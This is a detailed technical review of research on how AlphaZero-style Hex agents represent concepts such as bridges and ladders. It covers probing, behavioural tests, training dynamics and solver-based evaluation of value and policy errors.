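| Bridge, layer 6 | 93% | 68% | 25 points |
| Bridge, layer 9 | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Escape, layer 9 | 98% | 94% | 4 points |

At layer 6, the bridge probe classifies 465 of the 500 test boards correctly (93%) and the control classifies 340 (68%), so the selectivity is 25 percentage points. The escape probe is more accurate than any of the bridge probes, but its selectivity is only 4 points because its control does nearly as well.

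Lovering and colleagues report selectivity at the layer where the probe has the highest test accuracy. In the invented example, they would report a selectivity of 25 points for the bridge, the value at layer 6, even though selectivity is higher at layer 4.

The scrambled control works particularly well for Jones's agents because their networks have no board geometry built in. Before training, scrambling the cells should make no difference on average, so selectivity should be close to zero. With a convolutional network, probes might do better on the original boards even before training. High selectivity in grubby is therefore good evidence that the network learned something about how the cells are arranged during training.

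The network's first layer supports this conclusion. Lovering and colleagues extracted each cell's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in that layer, and compared the embeddings using dot products. In the trained network, the cells with the most similar embeddings were nearly always neighbours on the board. The main exceptions were along the top and bottom edges.

### Which concepts the probes detected

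Selectivity was high for the short-term concepts and slightly lower for the long-term ones. The researchers show the scores as bars without printing the values, so the general pattern is clearer than the size of any difference.

Dead and captured cells appear only in the long-term group, so comparing the groups partly means comparing different concepts. Only the bridge, crescent, trapezoid and span appear in both versions, so they provide the fairest test of the effect of connecting a template to the edges.

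Lovering and colleagues say probes detect bottlenecks and escapes easily, perhaps because these patterns occur along the edges and have fewer possible configurations.

Having few configurations could also make ladders easy for the control probes, which would lower selectivity. A bridge with one fixed slant fits in 56 or 64 places on the 9×9 board, depending on the slant, but a pattern attached to the bottom edge can only move sideways, so it has at most nine positions. Scrambling turns each position into a fixed set of scattered cells. A control probe with only a few such sets to learn can give high weights to their cells without using any information about ladders.

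A ladder concept could therefore have a low selectivity score even if the network represents it. If the control were right 94% of the time, even a perfect probe would have a selectivity of only 6 points.

These probes also don't test the hardest part of judging a ladder, which is working out whether a distant stone will let the attacker break through. A probe may be able to separate escapes from boards with the same stones scattered at random without using that information. A better test would use pairs of boards with identical ladders, where only one board has an escape in the right place.

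### Middle layers and final layers

The researchers plotted how often each layer gave a probe its highest accuracy. Accuracy tended to peak in the middle layers for long-term concepts and in the final layers for short-term ones.

The plots for grubby number the agent's layers from 1 to 9, although the researchers list eight in its settings. The plots for the other agents also have one extra layer. The extra layer is probably the input layer that Jones placed before the main part of the network.

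Lovering and colleagues compare the result with findings in language models, where information about syntax tends to peak in the middle layers and task-specific features are concentrated in the upper ones. They also cite a similar pattern in chess.

A possible explanation is that the final layers of a Hex network, which feed the policy and value heads, need to represent what matters for the next move and the likely winner. A short-term template matters for both. A long-term template may be more useful as an intermediate result, and later layers may keep what it implies for the current position but lose some detail about its shape.

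Another possibility is that short-term patterns take more steps to compute. To recognise that a bridge wins the game, the network has to detect the bridge and the chains that connect it to both sides. Every neuron in the first layer receives input from the whole board, but the network may still need several layers to combine this information.

The accuracy at every layer would help distinguish the explanations. If the final layers drop information about long-term concepts, accuracy for those concepts should fall clearly after the middle of the network. If short-term concepts just take longer to compute, accuracy for long-term concepts could stay almost level. A chart of the best layers cannot distinguish these cases, because it doesn't show whether the best layer is more accurate than the others by 20 points or by a fraction of a point.

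On short-term boards, the owner of the template is usually about to win. The final layers might make these boards easy to classify because they contain an estimate of the winner, even if they contain little information about the template.

Chance could also affect which layer scores best. With 500 test boards, an accuracy of 93% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so two layers with nearly equal accuracy could easily swap ranks on a new set. Because the best layer is chosen using the same test boards, its reported accuracy is also slightly too high on average. If the chart uses one result for each concept and seed, it summarises only 18 best layers for the long-term concepts and 21 for the short-term ones.

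The researchers chose the best layers by raw accuracy, so the scrambled control does not affect this result. The edge and ladder concepts appear only in the short-term group, so they could also contribute to the difference between the groups. Plotting selectivity instead of accuracy, and only for the four internal concepts, would be a stricter test.

Lovering and colleagues repeated the layer analysis on the other three agents, recent, baggy and vital, and present the results as replications across architectures.

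The replications make it less likely that the pattern is an accident of one training run. But the agent vital has only three layers in the plots, so its "middle layers" are a single layer. All four agents come from the same project and use the same kind of network and training method, so the results don't show whether a convolutional network would arrange the concepts in the same way.

### What else the probes might have detected

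The negative examples may make the larger templates easier to detect than they should be. A crescent, a trapezoid and a span each have four black stones close together, while the black stones on a negative board are usually far apart. If the network has a feature that responds to clustered black stones, a probe could use it to detect all three templates without having to distinguish a crescent from a trapezoid.

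Scrambling does not rule this out, because it also moves the four stones apart. A harder test would use trapezoids and spans as the negative examples for crescents, or move one stone of a crescent by a single cell. The study provides good evidence that the network represents how friendly stones are arranged, but weaker evidence that it represents each named template separately.

The generated boards also differ from the positions in the agents' training games. In self-play, both players place stones to build or block connections, while the generated boards contain stones placed at random. A probe might detect a bridge easily when there are few other stones nearby, but fail in a crowded position from a real game. Probes could also do worse on the generated boards than in real games, since the network might represent a pattern better in the kinds of position it was trained on.

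Lovering and colleagues defend the use of unfamiliar positions in general, arguing that performance alone makes it difficult to know whether a system is right for the right reasons or how it will handle new situations. Their behavioural tests adapt a method from language research that deliberately tests models outside their usual data. Their argument is a good reason to include artificial boards, but it does not show that the probes also work on ordinary ones. Researchers could check this by applying the trained probes to self-play positions in which a pattern-matching program has labelled the templates.

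The most important gap is causal, since Lovering and colleagues leave the effect of the detected representations on behaviour to future work. One way to study it would be to remove the information that the probe uses. Suppose a bridge probe has weights w and constant b, and the network produces activations h at the probe's layer. A researcher could replace h with

h′ = h − ((w·h + b) / ‖w‖²) w

This is the smallest change that puts the activations on the probe's boundary, where w·h′ + b = 0. The rest of the network would then run as usual. If White has just intruded on a bridge and the change makes the network much less likely to save the bridge, the information the probe detects probably affects the network's choice of move. The researcher would also need to try equally large changes in random directions, since any large enough disturbance could make the agent play worse.

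A negative result would be harder to interpret. The network might store the same information in several directions, so removing one would have little effect. The probe might also have found a direction that correlates with bridges but the later layers do not use.

### Attention maps on the 19×19 board

No independent replication of the probing study appears to have been published by October 2026, although the original experiments took only about 24 hours of graphics-card time. The field review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites the Hex research under another title, *Where, when & which concepts does AlphaZero learn?*

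*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides more recent evidence about virtual connections from a different kind of network. It introduced ResTNet, which alternates convolutional blocks with Transformer blocks. A Transformer block lets each cell take information directly from any other cell. Its attention weights show how much each cell draws on the others, so researchers can plot the weights for a chosen cell as a map of the board.

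Ju and colleagues trained a ten-block ResTNet to play 19×19 Hex, using 500,000 self-play games. It won 58.0% of games against MoHex, compared with 50.4% for a purely convolutional network with ten blocks. The 95% confidence intervals were about ±4 percentage points and overlapped slightly.

The researchers show two attention maps from Hex positions. In the first, the weights are highest on the black stones that Black needs for a winning connection across the board, and low on other black stones. They identify the highlighted areas in the second map as virtual connections.

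These are selected examples. The network has three Transformer blocks with four attention heads each, and every head produces a map for each of the 361 cells, so a single position yields 4,332 maps. Ju and colleagues took the two maps from different blocks, explaining that different blocks and heads may capture different kinds of knowledge. With so many maps, some could resemble a Hex pattern by chance.

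Ju and colleagues did run a large quantitative test in Go, where a ladder is a long sequence in which one player chases a group of stones across the board. They froze their trained networks and trained a new output to predict whether the chased stones would escape. On 166,500 test ladders, its accuracy was 80.0% with ResTNet and 59.2% with the convolutional network. Uncertain predictions counted as wrong, so random guessing would not score 50%. The Go networks had learned from human games instead of self-play.

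They report no comparable test for Hex. Researchers could make one by using H-search to find the carriers of virtual connections in thousands of positions, then measuring how closely each attention head's weights match them. They would need to choose the best head on one set of positions and test it on another, so that a lucky match would not count as evidence.

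## When concepts appear in training and whether the agent uses them

Jones saved 20 checkpoints of grubby during training. Lovering and colleagues ran their probes on each one to see when the concepts became detectable. They also gave each checkpoint positions that it could win only by playing the moves a concept requires. For most concepts, the agent started winning these positions before the probes improved.

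### How a behavioural test works

Lovering and colleagues modelled their behavioural tests on language research that uses simple sentences to check whether a model can handle something like negation. They generated 100 boards for each concept and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

Each board for a positive concept takes four steps to build:

1. Place the template somewhere on an empty board.
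2. Connect its stones to both of the owner's sides.
3. Give the opponent chains that run from their own sides up to the template, so that the opponent wins if the owner makes a mistake.
4. Add as few random stones as possible to make the position legal.

For example, suppose Black has one chain from d1 down to d4 and another from e5 down to e9. The stones at d4 and e5 form a bridge through e4 and d5. White has a5, b5 and c5 on the left, and f4, g4, h4 and i4 on the right. Black has nine stones and White has seven, so the program adds a stray white stone at g7 to make it White's turn.

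White now plays e4, which joins the chain on the right. Black passes the test by replying at d5, which links d4 to e5 and wins. If Black plays anywhere else, White takes d5 and completes a chain from left to right. If White had played d5 instead, Black's only winning reply would have been e4.

After White's move, the board has 63 empty cells, and playing in only one of them wins. An agent choosing at random would pass about 1.6% of such tests, so luck can't explain a high pass rate.

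But the agent could pass without recognising a bridge, because d5 also completes Black's chain and blocks White's. Lovering and colleagues accept that all their positive tests could be described as interrupting a chain that is about to win. They point out that pass rates differ between concepts, which suggests the template matters, but also say the rates are similar.

As a control, researchers could build boards where a single empty cell separates two black chains, there is no bridge, and Black is to move. If the agent first passed these tests at the same checkpoint as the bridge tests, the bridge tests might only measure whether it can finish a chain.

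### What improved first

Pass rates began to improve about halfway through training, and by the end the agent could use all seven positive concepts to win. MCTS improved before the policy head, which still rated wrong moves higher in some positions where the search found the right one. Lovering and colleagues say the agent could use the bridge about 60% of the way through training.

These seem to be percentages of the number of checkpoints, because the charts start at 5%, or one checkpoint in 20. Computation grew by a constant factor from each of Jones's checkpoints to the next. If that factor were 1.5, for example, the agent would have used less than 2% of its total computation by the tenth checkpoint and about 4% by the twelfth. The agent may therefore have learned to use bridges quite early.

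The right move began to get high scores before the agent chose it reliably. The researchers measured how often the right move had a z-score above 1, meaning that its score was more than one standard deviation above the average for all moves. This share rose before the pass rates did, and the researchers suggest that the agent had learned some "pre-conceptual" information that later became usable.

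Part of this lead comes from the choice of measure. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 16% of moves would have a z-score above 1, or ten of the 63 in the bridge example. Only one move can rank first, and it will nearly always also have a z-score above 1. The looser measure was therefore almost certain to rise at least as early as the pass rate.

Lovering and colleagues also compared the behavioural tests with the probes. They found that behaviour first improved, by their threshold of 5% over the baseline, before probe accuracy did. Both levelled off near the end of training. The two ladder concepts were exceptions, because probes could detect them easily from early on.

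The agent's Elo rating rose over the same period, according to the study's supplement. An agent that is getting better at Hex will probably improve on most tests of specific skills, so the similar timing is only weak evidence of which skills made it stronger.

### Did the search find the concepts first?

Lovering and colleagues think a concept first appears in the search, through lookahead, and the network learns it later as the policy head is trained to match the search. They note that the order could have been reversed. Because the value head is trained on game results, the network might have represented bridges first and so given the search better value estimates.

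However, every checkpoint runs the same 64-node search with different network parameters. If MCTS passes more tests at one checkpoint than at the previous one, the network's values or move probabilities must have become more useful to the search. The network can therefore help the search find the right move before the policy head gives that move the highest probability, or before a linear probe can detect the template.

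The search also has an advantage over the policy head in these tests because it can look ahead by applying the rules. If a simulation plays d5 in the bridge example, the game ends in a win for Black, so the search doesn't need a value estimate from the network. With 64 nodes and 63 possible moves, even an untrained agent might find d5, although poor estimates could steer the search towards other moves.

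The comparison with the probes has a different problem because the same 5% threshold can favour the behavioural tests. Suppose the pass rate rises from 0% to 100% while probe accuracy rises from 65% to 95%, at the same relative pace. When each has covered a tenth of its range, the pass rate is 10% and probe accuracy is 68%. If the threshold is a rise of five percentage points, only the pass rate has crossed it. If the threshold is instead 5% of the starting value, one extra pass in 100 could be enough to cross it.

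The threshold's effect depends on how quickly the agent learns. If both measures covered their whole range within three checkpoints, the threshold would shift their order by less than one checkpoint. Chance variation might even make the probes look early, because the standard error is about 2.1 percentage points for an accuracy of 65% on 500 boards, compared with about 1.3 for a pass rate near zero on 100 boards.

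The two measures also cover different situations. In every positive behavioural test, the template is connected to the edges, so the test covers a short-term concept. The probe results average the short-term and long-term versions of a concept where both exist. Comparing the behavioural tests with only the short-term probes would be fairer.

A linear probe can also miss information that a network already contains. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson and Björnsson trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to compress a chess position into 32 numbers. During training, a linear probe on the compressed layer became less accurate at detecting whether White had a queen. The reconstructed position still contained this information, so the compressed layer must have contained it. A small neural network used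 as the probe tracked it better.

The same could happen in Hex. The late rise in probe accuracy may show when information about bridges became readable by a weighted sum, not when the network first acquired it.

The timing looks somewhat different in chess. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) found in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that many concepts emerged at about the same point early in training, when the network's move choices were also changing rapidly. They studied these choices without search, so the closest comparison in Hex is between the probes and the policy head. Material (the pieces each side has) predicted AlphaZero's value estimates early in training, while king safety and mobility became important later.

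McGrath and colleagues repeated their analysis on a second training run and found a very similar pattern. The three seeds in the Hex study can't show whether its results hold across training runs, because they all use the same trained agent. Results from the other three agents help, but each also comes from a single run.

A more direct test of the absorption account would be to remove the policy term from the loss, so that the network is no longer trained to copy the search's choices. If probes still detected bridges just as early, the network would not need to copy the search to represent them.

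### Learning which cells touch

Since grubby had to learn which cells touch, it plausibly learned the layout of the board first, then bridges, then larger patterns. This could also explain why the right moves began to get good scores before the agent could use the concepts.

Lovering and colleagues tested this idea by comparing the first-layer cell embeddings at each checkpoint. They looked only at the embeddings for stones of the player to move. If two cells have embeddings u and v, their dot product is

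u·v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ

where k is the number of values in each embedding. The researchers ranked the other cells by their dot product with each cell and checked whether the nearest cells on the board came first.

They scored the rankings with normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure that gives more credit for putting relevant items near the top. In its basic form, an item with relevance r in position i contributes

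r / log₂(i + 1)

The score is the sum of these contributions divided by the sum for a perfect ranking, so the maximum is 1.

For example, the corner cell a1 has two neighbours, b1 and a2. Suppose each neighbour has a relevance of 1 and every other cell has a relevance of 0. A perfect ranking puts the neighbours first and second, for a total of 1 + 0.63 = 1.63. If they come first and fourth, the total is 1 + 0.43 = 1.43 and the NDCG is about 0.88. The Hex study compared the rankings with the actual distances between cells, so cells beyond the immediate neighbours also affected the score.

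The score first improved about halfway through training. By the 15th of the 20 checkpoints, the nearest cells by dot product were almost all true neighbours. The match later became exact, then slipped slightly.

Lovering and colleagues found that this improvement came after the first improvements in the behavioural tests and at about the same time as the probes improved. This is evidence against the network simply learning the board first and then the concepts. The agent could start winning the tests without a complete map of the board because the search applies the rules for it. The network could also learn about particular groups of cells, such as d4, e5 and the two cells between them, before its embeddings reflected the layout of the whole board.

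The evidence covers only the first layer. Later layers could still combine information about neighbouring cells whose first-layer embeddings were not similar.

The score may also show progress late. The researchers' charts plot NDCG from 0.92 to 0.98. If they applied the 5% rule to a score that started at 0.92, the score would have to reach about 0.97, most of the way up the chart, to count as a first improvement.

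### Wasted moves and delayed wins

The negative concepts need a different test. Filling a dead cell cannot change who wins, so a player who does it effectively skips a turn. Lovering and colleagues started from boards with dead or captured cells and let the agent play both sides until the game ended. The agent passed the test if it never filled those cells.

The agent improved on these tests during training, but at the end it still played moves that could not affect the outcome in about 25% of them. Probe selectivity was also lower for the negative concepts than for the others.

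The 75% pass rate is hard to compare with the results for positive concepts, because a random player would sometimes pass the test by chance. If a third of the initially empty cells are still empty when the game ends, a random player would leave any particular cell alone about a third of the time.

Some moves in captured cells are also necessary. In the useless triangle with a black stone at d2, Black has captured d1 and e1, but the game does not end until Black completes a chain. If that chain reaches the top through d2, Black must eventually play d1 or e1. The researchers say the agent should never fill captured cells and describe no exception for this case, so the test may count some sensible moves as failures.

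Wasted moves may not affect whether the agent wins. Suppose a black chain runs from the top to d7, Black also has a stone at d9 on the bottom row, and c8, c9 and d8 are empty. Black can win immediately at d8. Black could instead play c9, which forms a bridge with d7 through c8 and d8. White can fill only one of those two cells, so Black wins on the next turn by playing the other.

Lovering and colleagues built a similar position by hand and ran the agent's search on it 100 times. In most runs, the search gave a higher probability to the move that delayed the win. MoHex would have finished the game at once, because it is programmed to choose the shortest winning connection.

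Another example comes from a self-play game in which Black had three bridges, one to the top edge, one in the middle and one to the bottom edge. Black could finish in three moves by playing one of the two cells in each bridge. Instead, the agent sometimes played a cell outside the bridges. This made no meaningful difference, because White could then attack only one bridge, and Black could repair it and still win.

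Nearly all of Black's moves in this position had values above 0.98, so the search had little basis for preferring the useful ones. The researchers continued the game 100 times, and the agent took more moves than necessary in 49 of those continuations.

This follows from the agent's loss function, which gives every win a target of +1, whether the game ends on the next move or 20 moves later. One remedy would be to multiply the value of a win by 0.99 for each move it takes. Winning immediately would then be worth 0.99, and winning on Black's next turn would be worth about 0.97. But the value head's estimate would then depend on how long the win takes as well as on who wins.

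AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, may have done something similar in its 2016 match against the professional Lee Sedol. Commentators described one of its late moves as slack, but its training also gave no extra reward for a larger or faster win.

Because the agent is indifferent to game length, the positive tests force it to respond. When Lovering and colleagues left out the opponent's connections to the edges, pass rates fell for the bridge, the edge templates and the three larger internal templates. The agent often had another way to win, so choosing a different move didn't mean it had failed to recognise the template.

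The researchers' explanation is reasonable, but pass rates alone can't distinguish a slower win from a mistake. A solver could check whether the agent's move still wins. Forced positions avoid the ambiguity, but they show only what the agent can do when its opponent is one move from winning, not whether it uses bridges to plan an attack earlier in the game.

### Testing whether the concepts affect play

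The order in which two abilities appear cannot show that one causes the other, and Lovering and colleagues ran no causal test. A simple first step would be to compare the probe and behavioural results position by position. If the bridge probe fails more often on the boards where the agent loses, that would strengthen the case for a connection, although something else that makes those positions difficult could still explain both failures.

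Pálsson and Björnsson used a more demanding approach in chess. They retrained the neural network that the chess program Stockfish uses to evaluate positions, each time leaving out positions that contained one concept. Each new version then played 9,000 games against the regular one.

| Concept removed from training | Loss in Elo |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
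| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

The probes detected the bishop and knight concepts with almost the same accuracy, but removing the bishop concept lowered Elo about twice as much as removing the knight concept. Across all six concepts, the accuracy of a linear probe correlated with the Elo loss at 0.69. The correlation rose to 0.92 when Pálsson and Björnsson used a neural-network probe and measured how much its accuracy fell after they removed the concept. Six concepts is a small sample, and removing positions can also remove other useful information.

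Researchers can also alter a trained network's activations directly. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The probes were much more accurate when given the agent's activations than when given the raw board, and their combined predictions often traced complete routes from boxes to targets.

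The researchers could then steer the agent onto a different route by changing the activations to represent that route, which is evidence that the agent uses this information. Bush and colleagues also found that these plans emerged during training at the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation before a move.

A similar experiment in Hex would add a bridge to the activations instead of removing one. Researchers could take a board where two black stones are one cell away from forming a bridge and change the activations until the probe detects a bridge. They could then have White play where it would normally intrude and see whether the agent replies as though it had a bridge to save.

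## Learned values compared with the solver, 2022 to 2026

A match result reflects only the mistakes that an opponent exploits, but on a small board a solver can check each move or value estimate against the exact outcome. Two projects have tested AlphaZero-style Hex agents this way. The first scored moves on 6×6 and 8×8 boards, and the second scored moves and values on 7×7 boards.

### Scoring moves on 6×6 and 8×8

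In *Experiments with Hex in OpenSpiel and AlphaZero*, Daliri (2022) trained convolutional networks with OpenSpiel, DeepMind's open-source library of games and learning algorithms. Judging the networks by playing them against MoHex with its solver running was slow, because there were hundreds of checkpoints to compare and 1,000 games took about 8 hours on the 6×6 board and 33 hours on the 8×8. Many games were also duplicates, and one batch of 1,000 on the 6×6 board contained only 75 different games.

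Daliri therefore built a test from solved positions:

1. The best agent for each board played 1,000 games against MoHex with random openings. These games contained 1,344 different positions on the 6×6 board and 10,547 on the 8×8.
2. MoHex has a command that lists winning moves, but it may leave some out. Daliri instead had the solver determine who wins after every legal move, starting with the fullest boards so that it could reuse earlier results.
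3. Daliri kept positions with few winning moves, up to five on 6×6 and from two to four on 8×8, and preferred those whose winning moves took longest to prove.

The final test has 200 positions for the 6×6 board and 500 for the 8×8, with each colour to move in half of them. The agent runs a search of 1,000 simulations in each position, then plays one move. Its score is the share of positions in which it picks a winning move. In a position with three winning moves among 40 empty cells, a random choice would have a 7.5% chance of being correct.

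Daliri left out 8×8 positions with a single winning move because that move is often obvious. Lovering and colleagues' bridge tests each have exactly one winning move, so Daliri's positions are probably harder. But Daliri's score measures the network and the search together, as the bridge tests do when run with MCTS.

### What forced openings changed

The agents did reasonably well against ordinary MCTS players but often lost to MoHex, and they sometimes made poor moves in unusual positions. Daliri suspected that self-play was too narrow. An agent that always starts from the empty board soon settles on certain openings and gets little practice against the others, including bad ones.

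Daliri widened the training by starting each game from a random position with one, two or three stones already on the board. The program chose their placements from all legal moves, good and bad. The 8×8 board has 64 possible starts with one stone and 249,984 with three. A baseline agent started every game from the empty board. The table gives each agent's best score during training.

| Start of training games | 6×6, Black to move | 6×6, White to move | 8×8, Black to move | 8×8, White to move |
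|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty board | 85% | 89% | 48.4% | 52.0% |
| One move | 96% | 99% | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Two moves | 96% | 95% | 54.8% | 60.8% |
| Three moves | 100% | 100% | 72.0% | 74.4% |
| One, two or three moves | 99% | 100% | 70.8% | 70.8% |

On the 6×6 board, some agents solved the whole test. On the 8×8 board, even the best agent played a losing move in about a quarter of the positions. These positions are hard, so the agents would probably make fewer mistakes in ordinary games. The scores are also slightly inflated, because each is the best of 101 or 201 checkpoints on the same test. The 8×8 baseline finished training at 42% with Black to move and 43% with White.

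Daliri concludes that forced openings help but that no combination is clearly better than the others. The two-move agent looks worse on the 8×8 board, where it averaged 11 to 19 points below the other three in the second half of training, but with only one agent for each setting, that could be chance. The evidence for an overall benefit is stronger because all four agents beat the baseline in every column, although each board has only one baseline.

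The test may also favour the agents trained on forced openings, because its positions came from games that started with random moves, and the baseline had less practice in such positions. This makes the comparison less even, but it also supports Daliri's suspicion that an agent learns less about positions outside the games it tends to play.

The results on the two boards do not show the limit of what AlphaZero can learn, because the runs lasted only 100 or 200 training steps, on ordinary processors, with 150 simulations a move. OpenSpiel's documentation describes its AlphaZero code as an illustrative re-implementation that is not designed to reach superhuman strength in Go or chess.

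### Learning from the next position

Raphaël Boige, Amine Boumaza and Bruno Scherrer checked values as well as moves in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*. On the 7×7 board, they compared AlphaZero with approximate value iteration (AVI), a simpler method that uses no tree search during training.

The two methods train their value estimates on different targets. AlphaZero uses the final result of the game. AVI uses the network's current estimates of the positions one move ahead. Its target for a position s is

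y(s) = max [R(s, a) − γV(s′)]

where a ranges over the legal moves and s′ is the position after a. The reward R is 1 if the move wins the game and 0 otherwise, V is the network's estimate for the player to move, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next.

Suppose γ is 1 and Black has three moves, leading to positions that the network values at −0.6, 0.1 and 0.4 for White. They are worth 0.6, −0.1 and −0.4 to Black, so AVI's target is 0.6. If Black blunders ten moves later and loses, AlphaZero's target for the original position is −1, while AVI's is still 0.6.

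AVI's target can also be wrong, because it depends on the network's own estimates. But finished games have known results, and accurate values can spread backwards from them one move at a time. If a program could update every 7×7 position exactly in each round, all the values would be correct after at most 49 rounds. NeuroHex used a similar rule in 2016, but learned values for moves instead of positions.

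In practice, AVI updates only the positions that its self-play games reach. During training, it plays the move with the best value 70% of the time and a random move otherwise. The random moves affect which positions it updates but not their targets, because each target is calculated from the best available move.

None of the 20 Hex runs diverged, even though training a neural network on its own estimates, with data from games that include deliberately inferior moves, can make the errors grow without limit. Boige and colleagues hypothesize that errors may partly cancel because an overestimate for one player becomes an underestimate for the opponent one move earlier.

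They kept the rest of the comparison as equal as they could. Both methods used the same main network, the same number of training positions and 2.4 million gradient updates. AlphaZero had five training runs at each of 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 simulations per move.

### Three measures of error

MoHex's solver supplied the exact outcomes. Boige and colleagues tested values and single moves on 445 positions from uniformly random play. For complete games, they used 128 positions in which each player had made one move, of which 64 were wins and 64 were losses.

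They measured three things:

- **Value error** is the average distance between the network's estimate and the exact outcome, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
- **Policy regret** is the average amount that the agent's move gives away. In Hex, turning a win into a loss costs 2 and every other move costs 0.
- **Error rate** is the share of complete games against the solver in which the agent does worse than the exact outcome of the starting position.

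Here is an invented example with four positions:

| Exact outcome | Network's estimate | Value error | Result of the agent's move | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Still winning | 0 |
| +1 | −0.2 | 1.2 | Now losing | 2 |
| −1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | Still losing | 0 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Still losing | 0 |

The value error is (0.4 + 1.2 + 0.1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.55, and the policy regret is 2 / 4 = 0.5.

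No move can make a lost position worse, so an agent's regret depends on how many of the test positions are wins. The same is true of complete games. The agent starts half of them in a losing position, so its error rate cannot exceed 50%, and a rate of 10% would mean that it turned 20% of its winning positions into losses.

Value error doesn't measure how often a network is right about the winner. A network that gave 0.1 to every win and −0.1 to every loss would always favour the right player but have a value error of 0.9. A network that output only +1 or −1 and was wrong in 45% of positions would have the same value error.

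### Results on the 7×7 board

More search improved AlphaZero's values, but AVI's value error was lower at every search setting, including 512 simulations a move, and the gap grew during training. AVI also had lower regret and a lower error rate than every version of AlphaZero, although it looked only one move ahead. Boige and colleagues plot these results as curves and don't print the numbers for Hex, including the share of positions that each method gets wrong.

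The matches between the two methods give more information about the size of AlphaZero's mistakes. With a win counted as +1 and a loss as −1, AVI averaged 0.38 ± 0.09 against AlphaZero with 512 simulations. Hex has no draws, so AVI won 69% of the games.

Two perfect players would have scored 0. Each pair of agents played every starting position twice, swapping sides, so each agent had the winning side in half of the games. Even if AVI won every game in which it had the winning side, it must also have won 19% of all games from the losing side. AlphaZero therefore lost at least 38% of the games it started from a winning position. At the lower end of the confidence interval, this minimum is 29%.

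The 7×7 agents' results seem far from Jones's, in which the best agents won about half of their games against MoHex. The starting positions may explain part of the difference. Jones's agents played from the empty board, where Black can choose a familiar opening, while the 7×7 agents started from 128 assigned positions, many of which they would probably never choose. The agents also differed in their networks and training, so this comparison cannot show how Jones's agents would do in the same test.

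The result was closer in Connect Four, with AlphaZero slightly ahead of AVI at 512 simulations. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* found inexact play in Connect Four and Chomp. When the researchers added move targets from the known solutions, play became perfect in Chomp and near-perfect in Connect Four.

### Swapping the value function

AlphaZero's mistakes could come from its policy head, its value head or the limits of its search. To isolate the value head, Boige and colleagues replaced the value estimates in AlphaZero's search with AVI's and kept the move probabilities and number of simulations the same.

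The error rate fell at every search setting the researchers tried, in both Hex and Connect Four. The original value head therefore caused some of AlphaZero's mistakes, and more search did not remove its disadvantage. The combined agent needs two networks, so the researchers treat it as a diagnostic test rather than a practical player.

AVI learned more accurate values than AlphaZero with the same main network, so network size alone cannot explain the difference. Unlike AVI's network, AlphaZero's also has to produce move probabilities, which may use some of its capacity.

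The training targets probably matter too. AlphaZero's value head learned from games in which both sides sampled moves in proportion to search visits, with added noise, so the results could often differ from the outcomes under perfect play.

### Limits of the 7×7 comparison

The 445 test positions may favour AVI because they come from random play. AVI made random moves 30% of the time during training, so it may have seen more positions like them. For Connect Four, Boige and colleagues also used positions from near-perfect play, but for Hex they had only the random set. AVI's advantage in complete games is better evidence that its values help in normal play.

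Random Hex games are also long. In batches of 10,000 games, Daliri found that they averaged 31 moves on the 36-cell board and 56 on the 64-cell board. The 7×7 sample therefore probably includes many crowded boards, with stones where no competent player would put them. A network could be inaccurate on those boards and still be accurate on positions from its own games.

The networks were small and fully connected, with 256 neurons per layer. Boige and colleagues note that convolutional networks generally generalise better on board games, so a different network might bring AlphaZero closer to exact outcomes. They checked their AlphaZero code against an independent implementation in Connect Four and found similar performance, but they report no such check for Hex.

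The solver was also an easier opponent than it could have been. MoHex determines which side wins but not how many moves the win takes, so it plays an arbitrary move when all its moves lose. The measured error rate could therefore understate the agent's remaining errors.

### KataHex's estimates of game length

KataHex is a Hex version of KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns through self-play in a similar way to AlphaZero. *Analysis of the length of optimal games of Hex game*, written by KataHex's developer, uses the program to estimate F(n), the total number of moves by both players on an n×n board when Black tries to win as quickly as possible and White tries to delay the loss.

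KataHex's developer added a rule that a game is a draw if neither player has connected within a move limit. Each training game used a random board size, from 1×1 to 27×27, and a random move limit. A slow win could become a draw, so KataHex's training favored quick wins, unlike that of Jones's agents.

With perfect play, each limit gives either a certain draw or a certain Black win. If the game is a draw at a limit of 23 moves but Black wins at 25, then F(n) = 25. The developer checked only odd limits, since Black makes both the first and the last move. The estimates up to 9×9 are:

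| Board | Moves in an optimal game |
|---|---|
| 1×1 | 1 |
| 2×2 | 3 |
| 3×3 | 5 |
| 4×4 | 9 |
| 5×5 | 13 |
| 6×6 | 19 |
| 7×7 | 25 |
| 8×8 | 31 |
| 9×9 | 37 |

The 3×3 value is easy to confirm. Black needs at least three stones to cross the board, so a win takes at least five moves, counting White's two, and the centre opening wins in five.

On boards up to 9×9, KataHex's estimated probability of a draw was always close to 0 or 1, so the developer is fairly sure of the results. On larger boards the estimates were often in between, and the developer used 50% as the dividing line. The fitted curve is

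F(n) ≈ 0.425n² + 0.515n

with an uncertainty of about ±0.04n² from 10×10 upwards. For an 11×11 board, this gives about 57 moves, plus or minus 5.

The developer says these results are not a proof. A network can give a wrong evaluation with high confidence, and so can a search that relies on it. KataHex also estimated the winner and game length for every opening on boards up to 9×9, but the developer warns that the 8×8 and 9×9 results may contain errors. Published solutions could confirm the winners but not the game lengths.

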